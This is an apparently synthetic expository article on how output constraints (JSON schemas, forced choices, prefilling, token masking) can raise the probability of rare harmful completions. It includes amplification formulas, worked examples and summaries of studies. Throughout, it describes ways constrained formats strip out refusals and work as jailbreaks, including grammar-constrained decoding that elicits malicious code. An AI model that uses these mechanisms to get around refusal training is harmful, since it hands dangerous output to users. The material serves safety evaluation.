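# Estimating how output constraints amplify rare harmful completions in language models

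## Output distributions, constraints and rare harmful completions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model computes how likely each possible continuation of a user's prompt is, and software draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes harmful answers rare but seldom impossible. Many applications also restrict the format of an answer, for instance to a set of named fields that another program can read. The restriction rules out some answers and redistributes their probability among the rest, including harmful ones. A harmful answer that almost never appears in free text can therefore become fairly likely when the format is restricted. Checking whether this happens for a given model and prompt requires estimating two probabilities, at least one of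 which is usually tiny.

### Tokens, temperature and the distribution of answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The full answer is called a completion, written x.

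The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of restricted output on this product rule. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of France, "Paris" might have probability 0.6 as the first token, a full stop 0.5 after it, and the end token 0.9 after that. The completion "Paris." would then have probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The other 0.73 would be spread over longer sentences that name Paris, answers in French and, with small probability, wrong or strange replies. The probabilities of all completions of a prompt add up to one, and together they form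 its output distribution.

Any particular long completion is very improbable. A completion of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion, even though each token was by far the most likely choice at its step. So the total probability of a set of texts, such as every possible wording of an explanation of how to pick a certain lock, usually matters more than the probability of one exact text.

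Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the software samples a token. At temperature 1.0, the software uses the probabilities as the model computed them. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, these become roughly 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer to the same prompt on every run, apart from small hardware effects. Some systems also drop the least likely tokens at each step, which can remove rare completions. The probability of a harmful completion therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

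### Constraints in use

A constraint, C, is a rule that completions must satisfy, and C also stands for the set of completions that satisfy it. The JSON schema is a familiar commercial example. JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields, and a schema lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value each may hold. An application's developer writes the schema because the answer goes to another program, which breaks on malformed input. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, gives the example of a sales email from which Claude must extract a name, an address, a subscription plan and whether the sender wants a demonstration. Anthropic warns that without enforcement, the answer may have invalid syntax, lack a required field or mix up data types.

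The provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar and enforces it through token masking, which sets the probability of rule-breaking next tokens to zero at each step and rescales the others. The same method can hold a coding tool to the grammar of a programming language, so that it produces only code that parses. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* extends it to the calls that AI agents make to outside software, such as a flight search. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that when the company introduced schema enforcement in 2024, its new model matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older model. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so the constraint probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

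People who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had the technique earlier. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* names two of the tools, llama.cpp and jsonformer. These users can impose any grammar, for any reason.

The constraint that a commercial service enforces can differ from the schema that the developer wrote. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns developers that a refusal may not match it, so the rule in practice is closer to "match the schema or refuse". An open-weight model constrained by a home-made grammar can refuse only if the grammar allows a refusal or includes a free-text field. Anthropic's decoder also does not support numerical limits such as a minimum of 100, so the company's helper software moves the limit into a written description of the field and, in some versions, checks the answer afterwards.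 Anyone measuring the effect of a constraint needs to know which rule the decoder applied.

A forced choice limits the output to one item from a short list. Developers write this list as an "enum" in a schema, for example to sort customer feedback into categories that a program can count. Benchmark designers also use forced choices, because a single letter is easier to score than a paragraph.

A fixed opening supplies the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Developers use it to set the format or skip pleasantries. If a system accepts an opening from the user, attackers use it to make the answer begin with agreement. Anthropic calls this technique prefilling and does not allow it with JSON outputs.

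The operator of a service chooses which words to ban. For example, a children's app might exclude profanity, and a company might not want its chatbot to name competitors. Enforcing such a ban takes more than blocking one token sequence per word, since several sequences can spell the same word.

Developers cap the length of answers to control cost and waiting time. The usual cap cuts an answer off after a set number of tokens. This differs from a full constraint, such as a rule that accepts only complete answers of fifty words or fewer, which excludes longer answers altogether. A JSON answer that is cut off may no longer match its schema, and Anthropic advises developers to retry with a higher cap.

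In filtering with retries, the developer's program draws a complete answer and checks it. If the answer fails, the program discards it and asks again. This needs no access to next-token probabilities. OpenAI lists repeated requests among the workarounds developers relied on before 2024. Retries remain useful for rules that are hard to express as a grammar, such as requiring generated code to pass a set of tests.

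Constraints can also apply to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Nguyen and colleagues classify these separately from constraints on format and constraints on validity (such as data type or length).

Asking for a format in the prompt shifts the whole output distribution but, unlike a decoding constraint, forbids no outputs. Cerebras, a company that runs AI models for developers, offers both options. The decoder enforces the schema when the strict setting is on; otherwise, the schema serves as a hint. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic combines the two by automatically adding a system prompt (background instructions) that explains the expected format to the model.

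### What counts as harmful

Defining the probability of harm requires a judge, which is a classifier, a program or a person that reads a completion along with its prompt and labels the completion harmful or not. The harm event, H, is the set of completions that a stated judge labels harmful, whatever their format. A completion that gives dangerous instructions belongs to H whether they appear in a JSON field or an ordinary paragraph.

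In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a collection of requests that a safe model should turn down. One of them asks for help with an email that tricks people into giving away their banking details. The judge is a language model trained for the purpose, and it gives each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The team counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would make H larger and every probability of harm at least as high. Automated judging is hard to avoid because the team drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, which is over three million answers per model and far more than people could read.

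### Why one in a million matters

A completion that turns up once in a million draws sounds negligible, and for a single user it nearly is. Deployed models answer far more often than that. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one answer in a million were harmful, the arithmetic would be:

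2,500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,500 harmful answers a day

The message count is probably higher by now. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT grew from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. The harm rate is only an illustration. It would have to be an average over all messages, most of which are far from any dangerous topic. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations.

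Angell and colleagues use a smaller example. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. (Some days would still pass without one. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, although a footnote in the paper treats the two quantities as equal.)

Output constraints are mostly used by developers, who access models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or over 21 trillion a day. This figure combines requests with and without a schema, but even a small share with one would amount to a great deal of constrained text.

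### What ordinary safety tests miss

Most safety testers collect many harmful requests, or search for jailbreaks (wordings that defeat a model's training), and then draw one or a few answers to each. Such tests have almost no chance of catching a one-in-a-million completion. Angell and colleagues showed how much they can miss by giving the same 313 requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. They took one greedy answer per request, and then 10,000 random draws at temperature 1.0.

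| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one request under greedy decoding and on more than fifty under repeated sampling. Repeated sampling also revealed a ten-point difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied under greedy decoding.

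Judge error may explain some of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would add, on average, one false alarm per request when each request is sampled 10,000 times. The wide spread in the last column suggests that such errors do not explain most of the rise, since the same judge scored all five models and flagged nothing in four-fifths of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. The models are also small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

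All of those draws were free text. Measuring a constraint's effect requires estimating the probability of H for the same prompt with and without the constraint. The amplification factor is the estimate with the constraint divided by the estimate without it. If H has a probability of one in a million in free text and one in a thousand under a schema, the factor is 1,000.

The comparison is fair only if the model, temperature, judge and prompt stay the same, and the prompt is the easiest of these to change by accident. Earlier researchers had reported that constrained decoding makes models worse at reasoning, but Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that most of the apparent loss came from differences in prompts and output formats, and little from the masking. The probability of a harmful answer seems to be at least as sensitive to the prompt. Angell and colleagues found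 that innocent rewording of a request could shift it by several orders of magnitude, so a few lines of format instructions in only one condition could easily have a much larger effect than the constraint.

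## Why restricting outputs can raise the probability of harm

With everything else held fixed, a constraint's effect on harm depends on which completions it removes. If it removes a larger fraction of the harmless completions than of the harmful ones, harmful completions make up a larger share of what remains, and in the opposite case their share shrinks.

### The amplification factor

The simplest case to analyse is exact conditioning, which discards every completion outside C and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If one valid completion was three times as likely as another in free text, it is still three times as likely under the constraint. The valid completions had a total probability of P(C), so dividing each one by P(C) makes them add up to one again:

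p(x | C) = p(x) / P(C) for every x in C, and 0 for every other x

Filtering with retries produces exactly this distribution, as long as the program keeps drawing until an answer passes.

To get the probability of harm under the constraint, add up these new probabilities over the harmful completions that satisfy it:

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C)

A similar expression gives the proportion of harmful probability that satisfies the constraint:

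P(C | H) = P(H and C) / P(H)

Both contain P(H and C). Substituting one into the other and dividing by P(H) gives the amplification factor:

P(H | C) / P(H) = P(C | H) / P(C)

By Bayes' theorem, restricting outputs to those that satisfy a constraint C multiplies the probability of harm H by P(C | H) / P(C), provided P(H) and P(C) are both above zero. This factor exceeds 1 only when harmful completions satisfy the constraint more often than completions in general do. For example, if half of harmful completions fit a required format but only a tenth of all completions do, weighted by probability, the requirement makes harm five times as likely.

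The formula also limits the factor to at most 1/P(C), because P(C | H) cannot exceed 1. The factor reaches this limit when every harmful completion satisfies the constraint. It also cannot exceed 1/P(H), because the probability of harm under the constraint cannot exceed 1. For example, a 20% probability of harm can grow at most fivefold.

1/P(C) is also the average number of attempts that filtering with retries needs to get one valid answer. A developer whose filter accepts nine in ten answers to a prompt therefore knows that the factor for that prompt is at most about 1.11. The acceptance rate has to come from the same prompt, though. Ordinary requests may fit a schema almost every time, while a dangerous request mostly draws prose refusals that do not fit. (Token masking, which most commercial decoders use, can push the factor above 1/P(C).)

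Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the correct answer satisfies the constraint, token masking never makes it less likely. The proof does not require the answer to be correct, so the result also applies to any single harmful completion that satisfies the constraint. The total probability of harm can still fall, because the constraint may remove other harmful completions.

### A worked example

Consider a dangerous request to a model that almost always refuses, and a constraint that requires a particular format. The numbers are invented.

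| Kind of completion | Probability in free text | Probability under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 0.9998 | 0 |
| Refusal in the required format | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer in the required format | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The valid completions have a total probability of P(C) = 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. The probability of harm under the constraint is therefore 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5, and the amplification factor is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. This equals 1/P(C), the largest value possible for this P(C), because every harmful completion fits the format. In 10,000 samples, the expected number of harmful completions rises from one in free text to 5,000 under the constraint.

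The constrained result depends only on the probability of harmful answers in the format relative to harmless ones in the format, so the 0.9998 does not affect it. If refusals in the format had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, harm under the constraint would be about 1% and the factor about 99. If both small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, harm under the constraint would still be 50%, and the factor would be five million. A very low rate of harm in free text is therefore weak evidence about the rate under a constraint.

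Other numbers give quite different results. In each row below, harm has the same probability in free text, 0.0001.

| Effect of the constraint | Refusals in prose | Refusals in the format | Harmful in prose | Harmful in the format | P(C) | Harm under the constraint | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises harm | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Leaves harm unchanged | 0.79992 | 0.19998 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1 |
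| Removes harm | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of harm stays the same, the constraint has discarded 80% of both the refusals and the harmful answers, so their ratio doesn't change. The constraint removes harm when every harmful answer is in prose and only refusals fit the format. P(C) is smaller in that case than in the 5,000-fold case. A small P(C) allows harm to rise by a large factor, but whether it rises depends on which answers the constraint keeps.

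### Why refusals are easy to lose

The 5,000-fold example assumes that nearly all of the model's safe responses are prose refusals. Real models often come close to this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

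Safety training also has most of its effect on those opening words. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, which had not yet had that training. They gave both the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. In supervised training, a model imitates examples written by people, who do not naturally write answers that start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

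*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why training has little to correct in the later words of a refusal. After the first words, even a base model expects the refusal to continue. The paper's theorem shows that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient (how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a change in the model's parameters) is at most a constant times √(2ε). With ε at 0.01, this limit is about 0.14 of the constant. However, the paper treats probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the limit is the full constant, with no reduction. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case. Measurements on two Llama models still support the general idea, since the base models' confidence rose sharply after the first few tokens.

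Newer training methods may extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text more strongly between tokens 20 and 100, averaging 9.0 on the paper's measure of suppression across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, though it cites Qi and colleagues for this.

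The wording of refusals is changing too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused without giving a reason, often in set phrases, and that the newer models in the study behaved differently. However, a constraint that doesn't allow prose excludes refusals that give reasons as well as those that don't.

An output constraint can exclude refusals at the first token. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to a set of hazardous questions began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. A JSON object has to begin with a brace, so a schema with no exception for refusals would rule out nearly all of these refusals. Any that remained would have to take a form that the model rarely produces.

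### Refusals when the format is only requested

Most of the recent evidence on format and refusal comes from experiments where the prompt specified a format but the decoder didn't enforce it, so the models could still refuse.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both in open form and with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Under forced choice, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open-form attempts. The main cause was the instruction, which lowered the probability that Llama would open with "I" on such questions from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling Llama only that the question was multiple-choice, without asking for a single letter, left the probability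 between 0.34 and 0.52.

The team also tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing inside the model. They focused on attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and switched off ten in Llama that pushed the model towards an answer letter. This raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The recovery was small and did not occur in Qwen.

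These figures affect how to read an amplification factor. Suppose the 0.95 that remains after the instruction all belongs to valid letters. Enforcing the choice of a letter would then multiply each letter's probability by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Without the instruction, letters have at most half of the probability, so enforcement would at least double each one. A prompt that asks for the format can thus have a small amplification factor and a high rate of harm, because most of the refusals had already gone from the baseline. (Whether a bare letter counts as harmful at all depends on the judge. Epifantsev and colleagues treat a correct letter as evidence of what the model knows.)

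Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm more directly in *When Choices Become Risks*. Across 14 models, the share of answers with substantive harmful content rose from about 5% for open questions to just over 50% when models had to choose among options that were all harmful and included no refusal. The format accounts for only part of the rise, because the options themselves supplied harmful material and the wording of the request also changed.

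Differences in scoring can also make one format look safer than another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same benchmark items. Models looked safer in the open-ended version, by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers but used a model to judge open answers, and cautions that the gaps reflect the whole procedure, including the scoring. The same caution applies to the comparison by Epifantsev and colleagues, who searched open answers for refusal phrases but looked only at the most probable next token under forced choice.

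Refusals also drop when models call outside tools, a more common kind of structured output. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower for the tool tasks, with the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Refusals fell by 6.4 to 38.9 points even when the models could see the tools but were told to reply conversationally. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in both settings, which suggests that the models could still detect the harm.

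In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. When tools were available, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The prompts for the tool version were worded differently because they named specific tools, so these percentages also include some effect of the wording.

A model can refuse a request in prose while carrying it out through a tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a written refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of harmful tool calls. A judge that read only the prose would label those turns safe. The same study trained several models on prose refusals alone, and the training sometimes carried over to tool calls. In three cases the models made fewer harmful calls and kept at least 94.9% of their harmless ones. Other models stopped calling tools for harmless requests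 or produced repetitive output.

### Evidence from an enforced constraint

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) tested ten models on four benchmarks, two of which measured harm. They report that constraining the output with a code grammar raised the rate of harmful code by more than 30 percentage points on average. They attribute the rise to safety training that teaches refusal almost entirely in natural language, which fits the account above.

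Even without the constraint, malicious requests in that study drew harmful answers more than a fifth of the time on average, so the average rate could not have risen even fivefold. The result shows a shift in common outcomes and does not estimate a rare probability. It leaves open whether a constraint can make a one-in-a-million completion common.

### Constraints that lower the probability of harm

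The formula gives a factor below 1 whenever harmful completions satisfy the constraint less often than completions in general. Qi and colleagues measured such a case by making base models begin their answers with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B.

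Having a model continue from a fixed opening is exactly equivalent to conditioning on answers that start with that opening, so dividing these rates gives the amplification factors. Calculated as ratios of average rates across the benchmark, the factors range from 0.03 to 0.24 for Llama and from 0.01 to 0.17 for Gemma. These factors also concern common outcomes.

A list of options can protect in the same way if everything on it is harmless. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful questions but replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, substantive harm appeared in 0% to 2.0% of answers from four models, compared with 26.7% to 71.0% with the original options. The models still usually picked an option rather than refusing, but they had little harmful material to choose from. The format was again requested, not enforced. If a list is enforced and the judge would never label any of its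 items harmful, the probability of harm is exactly zero, whatever the model would have written in free text.

A constraint can also avoid amplifying harm by allowing refusals. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field that the developer's program can detect, and Anthropic marks them with their own stop reason, a code indicating why the answer ended. In the 5,000-fold example, accepting prose refusals alongside the required format would raise P(C) from 0.0002 to 1. The probability of harm would stay at 0.0001, so the amplification factor would be 1.

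Adding a refusal option works only if the model uses that option to refuse. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit refusal to the list of options, unsafe answers fell to between 0.3% and 6.7% in five of six models. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, they fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. That model picked the refusal option in 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. If a filter removed the refusals in the model's own words and kept everything else, about 97% of the remaining answers would be unsafe (64.7 out of 66.7).

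Rules about length can raise or lower the probability of harm for the same reason. Suppose a rule accepts only complete answers of fifty words or fewer, and that 90% of a model's refusals fit but only 5% of its harmful answers do. If nearly all answers are refusals, the rule multiplies the probability of harm by about 0.05/0.9, or 0.06. But some refusals are long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that runs to 325 tokens. For a model that usually refuses at that length, the rule would discard most of the refusals, and the probability of harm would rise if harmful answers fit the limit more often than refusals did.

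## Token masking and exact conditioning give different harm rates

The amplification factors calculated so far assume exact conditioning, which preserves the relative probabilities of the valid completions. Most commercial decoders use token masking instead, which usually changes those probabilities. The same model, prompt and schema can therefore have very different harm rates, depending on how the software enforces the schema.

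### How masking changes the probability of a completion

At each step, a parser tracks where the text stands in the grammar and finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid completion. The total probability of these tokens is the valid mass of the step. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by the valid mass so that they add up to one. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this procedure and notes that it needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not give to outside developers at the time.

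Write Zₜ for the valid mass at step t. An allowed token then has the masked probability

q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Zₜ

Multiplying these over all the steps gives the probability of the whole completion. The numerators multiply to p(x), so

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ) for every x in C

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, and Nguyen and colleagues both derive this formula. Exact conditioning divides every valid p(x) by the same number, P(C), whereas masking divides each p(x) by the product of the valid masses along that completion's path. If the model gave nearly all its probability to forbidden tokens at some step, the valid mass there is tiny, so masking sharply raises the completion's probability.

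The formula covers only completions that finish. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) points out that masking may never produce a complete answer, for example if the model keeps opening new brackets. A length cap cuts these answers off. Evaluators should still include them in the total when calculating a harm rate.

### An example with two branches

Suppose a schema accepts either an object containing a list of steps or the word "null", and a user sends a dangerous request. The first token is a, an opening brace, with probability 0.9, or b, the word "null", with probability 0.1. The schema allows both. After the brace, the model nearly always starts an "error" field to hold a refusal, but the schema has no such field. The valid mass there is 0.001, and every valid ending lists harmful steps. After "null", the model stops nine times in ten and otherwise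 adds a forbidden explanation in prose. The valid mass there is 0.9, and every valid ending is harmless. No other completion is harmful, and the constraint removes nothing after the second token. (These numbers are invented.)

The probability of a valid completion is P(C) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909. The probability of harm in free text is P(H) = 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009.

| First token | Valid endings | Probability of a valid ending in free text | Under exact conditioning | Under token masking |
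|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Harmful | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.9 |
| b | Harmless | 0.09 | 0.9901 | 0.1 |

Exact conditioning divides both free-text probabilities by 0.0909. The harm rate becomes 0.0009/0.0909, or about 0.0099, an amplification factor of 11. A developer who filters answers and retries without limit would see this harm rate.

Masking doesn't change the first step, because both tokens are allowed. The software picks the brace 90% of the time. It then blocks the "error" field, which raises the probability of the harmful continuation from 0.001 to 1. The overall probability of harm is 0.9, and the amplification factor is 0.9/0.0009 = 1,000.

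A filter throws away a refusal in the "error" field and starts again from the first token, so the next attempt may begin with "null". A masking decoder cannot undo the brace it has already written, so all the probability of the blocked refusals passes to the harmful answers that share their opening.

### Why the limit of 1/P(C) fails

Exact conditioning can multiply the probability of harm by at most 1/P(C), which is 11 in the example, because it divides the probability of every valid completion by P(C). Masking in the same example divides the probability of the harmful completions by 0.001 and that of the harmless ones by 0.9.

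P(C) is the average of these divisors over draws from the masked distribution, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909. This holds in general because q(x) times its divisor is p(x), and the sum of p(x) over the valid completions is P(C). The relation between q(x) and p(x) also makes the divisors useful as weights when estimating harm from constrained samples. Unless all the divisors are equal, some are below the average, and masking multiplies the probability of those completions by more than 1/P(C). The limit of 1/P(H), about 1,111 here, still holds.

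Masking can also give a lower harm rate than exact conditioning. If the valid endings after a were harmless and those after b were harmful, the harm rate would be 99% under exact conditioning and 10% under masking. An evaluator therefore cannot use either rate as an upper bound on the other.

The two methods agree when the divisor is the same for every valid completion. This is true for a fixed opening, and for a forced choice between single letters if the software stops after one token.

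### Distortion in real models

Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give a code-completion example that closely matches the two branches. They asked a model to fill in the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a programming library. The model preferred `matrix_rank`, which PyTorch 2.0 no longer has.

| Function | Available in version 2.0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
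| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` (correct) | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` (wrong) | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The token "matrix" had a probability of 60.46% and stayed allowed because other available functions begin with it. After "matrix_", the token "rank" had a probability of 99.59%, but the decoder blocked it, and most of that probability went to "power". Masking made the wrong function, `matrix_power`, about 290 times as likely. Li and colleagues calculate that after a correct adjustment for the missing function, "matrix" would have a probability of 0.55%. The probability of `matrix_power` could be no higher, since it begins with that token. So nearly all of the increase came from masking rather than from the rule that the function must exist.

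To test how common the problem is, the team collected 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another library, that are available in version 2 only under a longer name. Four code models produced the correct longer name 10% to 21% of the time with masking and greedy decoding, and 45% to 61% of the time with AdapTrack, which lets the decoder go back and change earlier tokens. The gains were much smaller on two general programming benchmarks, where AdapTrack's best relative improvement over masking was under 8%. The distortion seems to be large mainly when the constraint forbids what the model was most likely to write, which is also what happens when a schema forbids refusals.

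Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same completion. It is zero when the distributions are identical. They show that a single step of masking moves the distribution by log(1/Zₜ), and that these amounts add up along a completion to what they call a "projection tax". They also show that masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but the total change can still be larger than necessary. In the two-branch example, masking has a divergence of about 6.2 from free text, while exact conditioning has log(1/0.0909), or about 2.4, which is the minimum for any distribution that produces only valid completions.

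Their remedy is draft-conditioned decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the structured answer under masking with the draft in its input. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the valid masses are larger and masking changes the model's distribution less. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the answer in a JSON field. The valid mass was near zero for the early tokens and never reached 0.53. Plain masking gave the wrong answer, 27, while drafting first gave the right one, 14. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

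The study measured accuracy, so the effect of drafting on harm is unknown. For a dangerous request, the draft would usually be a refusal, and the second stage would have to fit it into a schema that may have no place for one. The draft might make a harmless valid answer more likely, such as "null" in the two-branch example, but this would need testing.

Studies disagree about how much masking hurts performance. On a set of mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues found that describing the schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and that enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to prompts and output formats rather than to masking.

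Differences in schemas and scoring probably explain much of this. The schema in Reddy and colleagues' example has only an answer field, so enforcing it also stops the model from working through the problem first. Nguyen and colleagues use a JSON schema that includes a reasoning field, and they count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format. On school mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 86.7% with JSON enforced but 0% when the prompt only asked for JSON, because just 0.2% of its answers could be parsed. An evaluator of harm should not score the free-text condition this way, because the baseline would then omit harmful answers in the wrong format, which would inflate the amplification factor.

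Masking can severely distort the probabilities of valid answers, even though Nguyen and colleagues proved that it never makes a valid answer less likely. Every valid mass is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers a probability, but some probabilities rise far more than others. In the PyTorch example, the correct function became slightly more likely but still fell behind a function that had started at 0.20%. The accuracy results are weaker evidence about rare completions than the theorem, because most experiments used greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per prompt.

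### Getting closer to exact conditioning

To reproduce exact conditioning one token at a time, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to finish a valid completion. In the two-branch example, this gives 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for a and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for b. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.0099 and 0.9901, which match exact conditioning. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this correction in *The Parser Already Knows* and note that computing it exactly is intractable because it requires a sum over all possible continuations.

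Filtering with retries avoids the calculation but can discard nearly all of its draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 answers satisfied their grammar, a rate of about 250 attempts per valid answer.

Researchers working on grammar-aligned decoding look for ways to sample valid text with less computation while keeping the model's relative probabilities. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking distorts those probabilities and proposed an algorithm called ASAp. It starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a valid completion. Each draw reveals some dead ends, and ASAp subtracts their probability before the next draw. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares this to sampling without replacement.

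ASAp converges to exact conditioning only as the number of draws grows without limit, and early draws can be poor approximations. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 draws from ASAp were further from exact conditioning than draws from plain masking. ASAp can also be very slow. Özgü and colleagues needed about 84 minutes for a single draw under a full grammar for SQL, a database language.

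CARS, an algorithm by Parys and colleagues, also records dead ends, but every draw it accepts follows exact conditioning. It starts with ordinary free-text sampling. After each draw, it records every invalid token that could have come next at any point in the answer and subtracts those tokens' probability from future draws. It rejects invalid answers instead of forcing them to continue.

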